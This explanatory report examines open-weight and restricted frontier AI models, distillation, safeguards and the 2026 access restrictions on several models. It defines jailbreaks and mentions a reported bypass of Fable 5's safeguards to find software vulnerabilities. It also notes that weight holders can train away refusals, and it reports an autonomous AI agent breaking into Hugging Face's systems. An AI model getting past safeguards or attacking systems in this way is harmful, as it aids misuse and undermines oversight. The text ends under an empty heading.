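# Open-weight models and access to frontier AI: effects on open-source progress and on jailbreak research

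## Open weights, restricted models and jailbreaks: the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, including computer code. Its abilities lie in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. Some developers publish these numbers so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and change the model. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access, and they offer a few of their strongest models only to customers they choose. People who build or favour open models object that such limits will leave the open alternatives behind. Safety researchers worry that they cannot find the flaws in a model they cannot reach. But a widely available model could also help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. That risk depends partly on how well the model's protections hold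 when users try to get round them.

### How developers build a model

A rival's model can help a developer far more with some stages of training than with others, so the stages matter to the dispute. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

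Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example answers. The developer pairs many requests with good responses and adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more likely. The examples can come from people or from another model, and this is the main way developers use a stronger model's outputs to train a weaker one.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts, using a reward that scores each one. The reward may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers rely on this stage to produce models that write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the final answer. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, relays researcher Nathan Lambert's point that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically takes large-scale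 reinforcement learning. A company that trains on a rival's answers would probably still have to build its own infrastructure for this stage.

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and they usually put the finished model inside a larger system with filters, search tools and hidden instructions. Anyone who downloads the model gets the trained refusals, because they are part of the weights, but not the filters on the developer's server.

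### The steps of access

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and making it fully public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Irene Solaiman with describing release as a gradient, with a different trade-off between control and openness at each point. It credits Toby Shevlane with the idea of structured access, in which a developer offers a model's capabilities through an interface it controls, so it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke permission. The table simplifies the gradient to five steps.

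| Step | Who can query the model | Training on its outputs | Reading its internals | Modifying it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | The developer's staff | The developer only | The developer only | The developer only | Google's Flamingo |
| Vetted users | Organisations the developer selects | Terms usually forbid it for rival models | No | Rarely | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Public service | Anyone who accepts the terms | Technically possible; terms usually forbid it for rival models | No | Sometimes, through a fine-tuning service | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 |
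| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Depends on the licence | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 |
| Full open source | Anyone with the hardware | Yes | Yes, with the training data and code | Yes, and users can rebuild it | OLMo |

A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. A restricted model is a closed model that the developer offers only to selected users or does not release at all. Users of a closed model have black-box access, which means they can see its inputs and outputs. Anyone who holds a model's weights has white-box access, which means they also have access to its internals.

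In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define a closed model as one that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure that may involve several models and filters, and returns text. They define an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, a description of its architecture and enough code to compute the full probability distribution over possible outputs for any input. Its users can therefore see how likely every other word was and examine the computation that led to the output, which users of a closed model cannot do.

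A model needs more than downloadable weights to be open source. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source software, requires in its *Open Source AI Definition* that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the parameters, the training code and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Data that the developer cannot share may be left out if they are described completely. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the label "fully open source" for releases that include the training data themselves, such as OLMo, from the research institute Ai2. This stricter sense is more useful for judging whether outsiders can study or rebuild a model.

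Few releases meet either standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data information the Open Source Initiative asks for, though it describes a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. Most of what the press calls open-source AI is therefore open-weight AI. A company can easily build a product on such a model, but a researcher may be unable to find out which training data produced a behaviour.

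Publishing weights is also irreversible. As Bengio and colleagues note, hosting sites can delete their own copies but not the copies that people have already saved. A developer that runs its model as a service can patch it or switch it off for everyone the same day. Partly for this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes further levels of access between a hosted service and a free download. Credentialed researchers could download the riskiest models through a verified-access programme, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data, while others could experiment in a closed environment without handling the raw weights.

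### Distillation, safeguards and jailbreaks

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company might, for instance, have a strong model write out solutions to ten thousand algebra problems and then fine-tune a small model on them. Helen Toner (2026), in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces the method to work by Google researchers in 2015 on image and speech recognition. Today the word mostly covers something simpler, prompting one model for text that then serves as training data for another. (Epoch AI's essay calls this usage inaccurate, but it has stuck.)

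Most distillation is routine. Google makes its fast, cheap Flash models by distilling its larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research with little objection. The leading US companies do object when someone uses their models' outputs to train a competitor, which they treat as a breach of their terms of service. Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, stresses that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development, chiefly the making of training data, but cannot copy a whole model, because the student's developer never obtains the teacher's weights.

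A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Examples include refusal training and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as dangerous. When Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers in front of the model to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. If a classifier detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests as well, and reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

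A jailbreak is an input technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a pupil jailbreaks a tutoring program by finding a wording that makes it reveal a quiz answer. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, as if the pupil's wording revealed the answers to nearly every quiz in the course.

How alarming a jailbreak is depends a good deal on its reach. In the classification used in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), a minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the classifier was blocking only as a precaution, a narrow harmful jailbreak obtains a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one obtains a whole class of them. The industry has no agreed scale of severity, but Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how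 many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Two successful jailbreaks of the same model can differ enormously on these criteria, so the number of successes is a poor measure of danger.

People who have a model's weights do not need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing or delete the filtering code that came with it. Özcan and colleagues add that fine-tuning a model for innocent purposes sometimes weakens its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change.

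### What "unrestricted" can mean

Much of the argument about access depends on the word "unrestricted", which people use to mean different things. They may mean that a model is available to everyone, that users may do what they like with its outputs, or that it has no safeguards.

Anthropic's June launch illustrates the difference between two of these, because it offered one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only with the safeguards on. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 and limited access to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

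Freedom to train other models on a model's outputs is a separate matter. Google can train its small models on its large ones because it owns both, and it could do so without releasing the large ones to any customer. Developers of open-weight models often give outsiders a similar freedom. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, complains that a Western laboratory can legally learn from a Chinese open model but is prohibited from using GPT or Claude outputs in the same way. An open-weight model whose licence permits such training may still refuse harmful requests as released by its developer.

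"Broad access" is best used to mean that anyone may use a model through a service, subject to its safeguards and terms. "Unrestricted access" is broader and means use without vetting and without limits on probing the model or training on its outputs. Neither phrase implies that the model lacks safeguards.

### The claims in dispute

The case against restricting frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, runs roughly as follows:

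1. Developers of open models learn from frontier models.
2. Restricting a frontier model cuts off that learning.
3. The open alternatives then fall behind.
4. Keeping them competitive therefore requires broad access to frontier models.

Much of the reasoning for the first three steps comes from Epoch AI's essay on how companies with about a tenth of a leading laboratory's computing power could keep up. They might invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. The essay judges distillation the most promising of the three. It adds that the leaders could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers, which would make it hard to keep up this way.

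How much this would matter depends on how much of the catching up distillation explains. The essay does not think it explains everything, and Toner doubts that it is even the main factor for Chinese developers. If they are right, a restriction could block distillation completely and still lengthen the lag only a little. (The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it; Epoch AI put it at four months on average for the early part of 2026.)

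The conclusion also does not follow from the third step, because broad access to a service does not include permission to train a competing model on its outputs. Fable 5 was open to everyone, but it had a classifier to detect attempts at distillation. A developer of open models that respected the terms could use Fable 5 to write code or run experiments, but could not train a rival model on its outputs. The argument from distillation works only if access is unrestricted. That is a much larger demand than broad access, and companies that sell their models have a commercial reason to refuse it.

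A parallel claim about safety is that jailbreak research needs free access to models. Michaelov and colleagues were writing about language-model research in general, but their analysis suggests where this claim is strong. They find that a closed model is sufficient for an existence proof, which shows that a behaviour can occur. Evaluating or comparing closed models is sound only in principle, because the provider may change the system between tests and outsiders cannot separate the model from the components around it. Closed models are unsuitable for research on a model's internal mechanisms.

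On that reasoning, an outsider with an ordinary account can show that a jailbreak works. Explaining why an attempt failed is harder, since the refusal may have come from the model or from a filter. An open-weight model removes these obstacles, but it is not the model behind the commercial service, and lessons from one may not apply to the other. Researchers also need permission to attack the model, which the right to use it does not automatically include.

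### Where jailbreak resistance comes in

Both claims depend partly on how well safeguards hold, because weaker safeguards strengthen the case for withholding a dangerous model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defenders and said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it decided its safeguards were strong enough, and it released Fable 5 on June 9.

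Three days later the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a single report, in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for over two weeks. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

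Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor. In its own tests, weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but the comparison is the right one. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that anyone may download, withholding the stronger model prevents little. Withholding a model is justified only if its capability is hard to get elsewhere and its safeguards are too weak to contain that capability.

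Better jailbreak resistance does more to justify broad access to a hosted model than to justify publishing its weights. A developer that hosts a model can rely on its classifiers and repair them when they fail. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals, so a developer deciding whether to publish them has to consider what the model could do without any safeguards.

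Weak safeguards give outside jailbreak researchers more to find, but they also make it more dangerous to let everyone test the model. Vetting testers is one way to reduce this danger, but it leaves the developer or a government to decide who counts as a researcher.

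## The argument that alternatives need broad access, and the replies to it

Control over who can use a model also worries people who have no interest in jailbreaks, because it affects which companies can compete. Their argument drew wide attention in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones, and US officials began considering action against Chinese models. Technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by early August, including OpenAI, which joined late. Anthropic was the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

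The signatories defended open-weight models but did not ask the developers of closed models to give everyone access. Most of the reasons people give for broad access are likewise reasons to want good open models to exist. Connecting those models with access to closed ones requires a separate claim about how open developers learn.

### Why people want strong open models

One reason is dependence on a few suppliers. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent their most important tools from a handful of firms and cannot inspect or adapt them. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, fears a single dominant company. The letter's signatories also argue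 that it is a security risk for everyone to rely on a few closed models, because each is a single point of failure.

Ben Thompson's Stratechery article *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* describes how the software platform Hugging Face faced a version of this problem in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems, and the security team wanted help with more than 17,000 log entries. The safeguards on leading US models could not distinguish the defenders from an attacker and blocked the team's requests, so the team ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. Vetted access to a closed model might also have worked, but only if the team had arranged it before the attack.

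A second reason is price. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares open models to generic drugs. Dozens of companies host them, usually for less than a tenth of what a frontier model costs per token (the small unit of text by which providers charge). Alderson expects that a great many customers would switch if the leading laboratories raised their prices fivefold, especially for undemanding work, and that this keeps the laboratories from doing so. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) uses bargaining theory to make the same point, that a credible alternative limits what a closed provider can charge even if nobody uses it.

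This is hard to test because it concerns prices that firms chose not to charge, and the evidence on customer behaviour is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of use on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that demand responds only weakly to price and that closed providers keep their pricing power for critical work. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one marketplace in which the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative price and capability. Thompson attributes today's high prices mainly to a shortage of computing capacity. If so, a better open model would not lower them much, because running it would still require scarce chips. The most plausible version of the price argument is therefore that open models restrain prices for ordinary work, which they can do if they are good enough for that work, even if they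 don't match the frontier.

National autonomy is a third reason, and its meaning varies by country. Sequoia Capital, which worries about American reliance on China, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using that version, but it depends on Chinese developers for the next one, and they may not be free to publish it. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese policy under which frontier models would face security review and the most sensitive would stay in the country. For many poorer countries, Chinese open models offer independence from American firms. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes them as the usual platform for "sovereign AI" projects across the Global South.

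The last reason is outside scrutiny. The signatories argue that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than one company. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that testers who hold the weights can imitate a real attacker more closely because they can use the same tools. Some of those colleagues work at Z.AI, the developer of GLM 5.2. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Sequoia favours open models but points out that nobody can prove by inspecting a model's weights that it has no hidden backdoor.

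### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

These reasons matter to the question of access to closed models only if open developers cannot keep up without those models. Sequoia and Thompson are the main proponents of the claim that they cannot. They argue that training on frontier outputs gives Chinese developers an advantage that law-abiding American developers lack. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay is the most careful attempt to judge how much such training could achieve.

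The argument starts from poorer developers' large disadvantage in compute (computing power). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. A poorer developer can compensate only by improving its compute efficiency more than its richer rivals do. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, and that a rich developer has ten units of compute and a poor one has one. A technique that doubles efficiency for both leaves the ratio at ten to one, whereas a technique that triples efficiency for the poor developer alone reduces it to about 3.3 to one.

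Poorer developers have no obvious advantage in inventing better methods. Scarcity pushes developers to be more efficient, and DeepSeek has produced some admired ideas. But testing ideas also takes compute, and laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions, including the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, also yield larger gains at larger scale. Richer companies can also pay more for talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. According to Epoch's article, richer companies are, if anything, more likely to invent faster.

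Copying ideas works better, and is sometimes quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a laboratory that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and its rivals would advance in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not eliminated the cost of finding out what works. A rich laboratory can also copy an open one, applying its published methods with ten times the compute.

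Using a rival's model, by contrast, mainly benefits the weaker developer. A leading developer gains little from a teacher no better than its own, while a weaker one can obtain training data that would have cost it much more to produce. Epoch's author guesses, from patchy evidence, that this can let a poorer developer get several times more out of its compute. But a student much smaller than its teacher cannot learn everything from it, and one that scores well on a few benchmarks may do worse on tasks that require broad knowledge.

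The essay concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Its author did not rule out a surprise, and by July there was some sign of one. Lambert wrote in *Open models recap* that he had expected rising training costs to widen the gap between open and closed models, but that it seemed to be narrowing. He suggested that Chinese laboratories may get more from their money, but also that they had obtained many more chips by getting round export controls. If the chips explain the change, Epoch's conclusion still holds, because the open developers would have caught up as their shortage of compute eased.

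Lambert also thinks distillation matters less than Thompson claims. Thompson thinks it matters more as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because they can use a frontier model as the teacher instead of building practice tasks from scratch. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, which would be extremely expensive and slow to grade with a model such as Fable. He thinks frontier outputs are most useful earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, which now accounts for less of a model's final ability. He makes a good case against using frontier models as graders, but using their outputs as early training data could still save a developer months in a particular field.

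### Proposals for lawful distillation

Sequoia complains that American developers are allowed to learn from Chinese open models but not from GPT or Claude. For example, Thinking Machines, a US company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own open-weight model. If Moonshot had learned from Claude, as Anthropic alleges, then Thinking Machines was acquiring an American model's abilities through a Chinese one.

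Sequoia proposes "controlled teacher access", in which frontier laboratories would sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. These companies could release the resulting models openly or keep them private. The rights could be limited to defined abilities and exclude the newest model, and the seller could meter and audit their use. The most sensitive biological and cyber abilities could stay off limits. Sequoia would begin with a voluntary market, but suggests that the government could eventually make such sales a condition of major federal AI contracts.

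Garry Tan has suggested an "American distillation regime" with fewer controls. He wants smaller US laboratories to be free to train on the outputs they pay for, and he thinks model providers overreach when they dictate what customers do with them. He would still let frontier models charge a premium large enough to sustain their business, a balance he calls "a tightrope". Thompson goes further and proposes a law that would bar terms of service from forbidding distillation, at least by US companies. In exchange, the law would confirm that collecting training data is fair use for developers.

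Sequoia and Tan are both investors, and startups of the kind they fund would benefit from cheaper models. That is a reason to check their premises, but hardly a reason to dismiss them. Foundation Capital, also an investor, openly acknowledges in *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* that everyone in the dispute is self-interested. It says most of the letter's signatories want models to be cheap because they buy them or build on them.

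The harder problem is that the laboratories' price premium will not last if a licensee can sell a model nearly as good as its teacher a few weeks later. Sequoia's delay and metering are meant to prevent this, while Thompson's law would leave the laboratories with little protection besides their prices. How much a change in the rules would add is also uncertain. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, also by Lambert, notes that the ban on building competing models has gone largely unenforced, and that Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. A change would therefore most help the cautious firms that have obeyed the ban.

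### The developers' reply

The laboratories object, first, that they spent enormous sums to produce their outputs. Anthropic complains that competitors use these outputs to acquire abilities far faster and more cheaply than they could develop them on their own. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Tan and Thompson reply that the laboratories trained on other people's writing, often without asking. This is a fair point about consistency, but it leaves open who will pay for the next frontier model if rivals can copy much of the benefit.

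*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) quantifies that worry with an economic model. In the model, the narrowing gap between open and closed models brings the developers who use them a benefit worth between 18% and 49% of annual market spending on models. The narrowing gap also makes each closed model lose value faster, so the company that built it captures a smaller share of the model's benefits. Both sides can use this result, because customers gain a lot now but the incentive to build the next model weakens. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the allegations of distillation are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

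Another objection is that distilled models may lose their teachers' safeguards. A student model learns from examples its developer selects, and if these contain no refusals, it is unlikely to learn to refuse. Distillation does not copy the teacher's filters either. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites US government tests that found Chinese open models far easier to jailbreak than American ones. Those tests do not show that distillation caused the difference, since the Chinese developers may have put less effort into refusals.

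The most serious objection is that nobody can recall released weights, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later. When it is unclear how dangerous a model is, waiting is therefore valuable because it keeps both options open. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set a lower alarm threshold for dangerous capabilities in an open release than in a hosted one. The letter's signatories and the AI Frontiers commentary both concede that release is hard or impossible to reverse.

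This argument applies to publishing weights, but not to letting the public use a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw. Waiting also preserves little if another developer has already published an equally capable model. Tse and colleagues also expect misuse of the very largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and retraining them takes substantial compute and expertise. But the argument does apply to licensed distillation, because once a licensee publishes its student model, the owner of the teacher cannot take back the abilities it sold. This is a good reason for Sequoia's exclusion of biology and cyberattack.

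Anthropic's position is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post of July 27 that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

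### Whether precaution protects incumbents

Supporters of open models answer that precaution also does harm. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that licensing rules and liability for misuse favor companies that control their models, because they can monitor customers and cut them off. Developers who publish their weights can do neither, and may be liable for what strangers do with them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which safety rules shield the largest firms from competition. Lambert expects a clumsy crackdown on distillation to hurt Western academics and small companies most, since they would lose the Chinese models they build on and need at least six months to replace them.

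These are serious drawbacks, but the dangers may still be real, and a rule can benefit Anthropic and still be justified. The AI Frontiers commentary also relies partly on a judgement from August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible help. That judgement now looks outdated, because eight months later Anthropic was withholding a model over what it could do in cyberattacks. The commentary's point about who bears the burden of regulation remains more convincing.

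The two camps are closer on remedies than their language suggests. The same commentary would accept a requirement for independent evaluation before release, and Amodei wants mandatory testing. But if the tests were inconclusive, the commentary would permit release by default, while someone persuaded by the irreversibility argument would wait.

### Does broad access follow?

Even if restricting frontier models slows open ones, it does not follow that access should be broad. The slowdown might be justified if the withheld model is dangerous enough. It might also be harmless if the main purpose of open models is to hold down prices for routine work and they remain good enough for that.

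There are other ways to help open developers and prevent the slowdown without giving everyone access to the frontier models. Controlled teacher access would let a few vetted companies learn from a model that the public cannot use. The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust action when they cooperate on security, if in return they release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring labs to release small counterparts to their frontier models. The July letter calls for public investment in compute, datasets and evaluation tools.

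Even if distillation were banned, broad access alone would help open developers in one way, by speeding up their research. Developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, and whoever has the best model can work faster. In its essay, Epoch judged this effect modest as of April but expected it to grow within a few years, and warned that it could widen the gap even if compute stayed the same. An open developer that cannot rent a frontier model to write code and run experiments would miss the speed-up and fall behind. This seems a better argument for broad access than the one from distillation, which requires permissions that broad access does not include.

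Lack of compute may limit open developers more than lack of access does. According to Cheung and Wang, leading Chinese founders say that a shortage of compute leaves China about two years behind the United States. Amodei wants distillation stopped, but still regards control of chips as the most efficient way to hold China back. Alderson points out that distillation requires a strong base model, which is expensive to pretrain. Open developers are also short of money. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) notes that they find it harder to earn back the cost of a model because anyone may host it, while closed developers charge for every query.

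Some evidence suggests that open developers depend less on compute than Epoch supposed. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, credits China's habit of sharing models and methods with keeping its laboratories near the frontier despite the shortage of compute. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough as teachers that developers don't need Claude or GPT. But learning from each other's models would also make open developers less dependent on access to closed ones.

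### The facts the argument needs

The case for broad access, in its strongest form, depends on these claims:

1. Open-weight models are close enough to closed ones to affect what customers pay or choose. A growing lag would undermine this, as would customers who ignore much cheaper models.
2. Frontier outputs add substantially to what a developer could achieve with its own reinforcement learning or with an open-weight teacher.
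3. Withholding a frontier model actually denies open developers that help. It does not if they can extract the outputs covertly, or use another model that is nearly as good.
4. Access is a tighter limit than compute or money. If well-supplied developers fall behind anyway for want of chips, opening more models will do little for them.
5. Having the weights lets outsiders find or fix flaws that they could not find through a service, and what they learn also applies to the commercial models most people use.
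6. Safeguards on hosted models hold well enough for the benefits of opening them to everyone to exceed the harm from misuse. For published weights, the benefits have to exceed the harm that the model could do with no safeguards at all.

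## Cases in which models were withheld

Between April and July 2026, the public lacked access for a time to three of the most capable American models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview by choice, a US export-control order led it to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If restrictions on frontier models hold open developers back, these cases are a natural place to look for evidence. Open developers have also faced other limits for much longer, and some of them have begun to withhold their own models.

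### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview at the start of April. It offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, because it was worried about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's maintainers) in critical infrastructure. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, though Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for the work.

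Only the programme's partners had access to Mythos Preview, which excluded the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models. Nobody lost access to a model they had been using. Google, which publishes the open-weight Gemma models, was a partner, but the partners were given access for defensive security work, not for building rival models.

Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in early June. That brought the total to around 200, in more than 15 countries. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to join. 9to5Mac (2026) relays a report that Samsung and NATO were among them.

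The restriction has ended for only some purposes. Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, according to a statement quoted by the model-hosting company WaveSpeed. Fable 5 became the first publicly available model of the same class on June 9, after a wait of about nine weeks.

Access to the versions with fewer safeguards still depends on vetting. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current arrangement, in which cyber defenders and life scientists apply through verification programmes and, by default, let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Prices now start at $8 and $40 per million tokens, so cost is no longer the main obstacle. For most work, including ordinary programming and experiments, an open developer can get nearly all of the restricted model's ability from the public one, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the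 same underlying model, and on one test of scientific research tasks Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards.

### The export-control order of June 12

After a report of a jailbreak, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, so Americans lost access too. The order covered only the two new models.

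Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On June 30 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls after his department had evaluated what he called the "diversion risks". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Fable 5 returned worldwide through Anthropic's own services on July 1, 19 days after it became unavailable. Customers of the major cloud platforms and many Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, had to wait longer.

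Some effects continued after the order ended. Anthropic conceded that its new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one. It also promised designated government partners early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they could test the models and safeguards before broad release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

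Open developers lost little directly. Those who respected Anthropic's terms lost a research and coding assistant for under three weeks, but the terms had never allowed them to train their own models on its outputs. The larger effect was probably to strengthen the case for open weights in general, because the episode showed foreign customers that a hosted American model could suddenly become unavailable.

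### The limited first release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day the government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI previewed three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. The partners could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding agent, Codex, but wider access, including through ChatGPT, was left for later. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the partners as government-approved.

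The government's concern was again cybersecurity. OpenAI complied, but said the process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company saw the limited preview as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, while officials worked out how to implement an executive order on frontier models that President Trump had signed on June 2. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the models that Thursday, which made the wait 13 days.

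GPT-5.6 was delayed rather than withdrawn, so nobody's work was interrupted. An open developer who had planned to use it for research started about two weeks late.

### Limits with no end date

Developers of open models have for years faced limits that apply to every new closed model. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid them from using its service to train competing models. These rules apply to American start-ups and Chinese companies alike, regardless of how dangerous a model is.

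Regional bans prohibit all use of a model. OpenAI began blocking API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate.

Hidden reasoning traces limit what paying customers can learn from a closed model. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full trace, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Developers who collect a closed model's outputs may therefore get correct answers without the detailed steps behind them, which makes the outputs less useful for teaching another model to reason. Open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 show their full reasoning to anyone who runs them.

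These limits are more relevant to the argument from distillation than the events of June are. They restrict the outputs that a student model would learn from, and they have lasted much longer than it takes an open developer to train a model. However, a determined company can evade them, for example by hiding its identity.

### Open developers that stopped publishing

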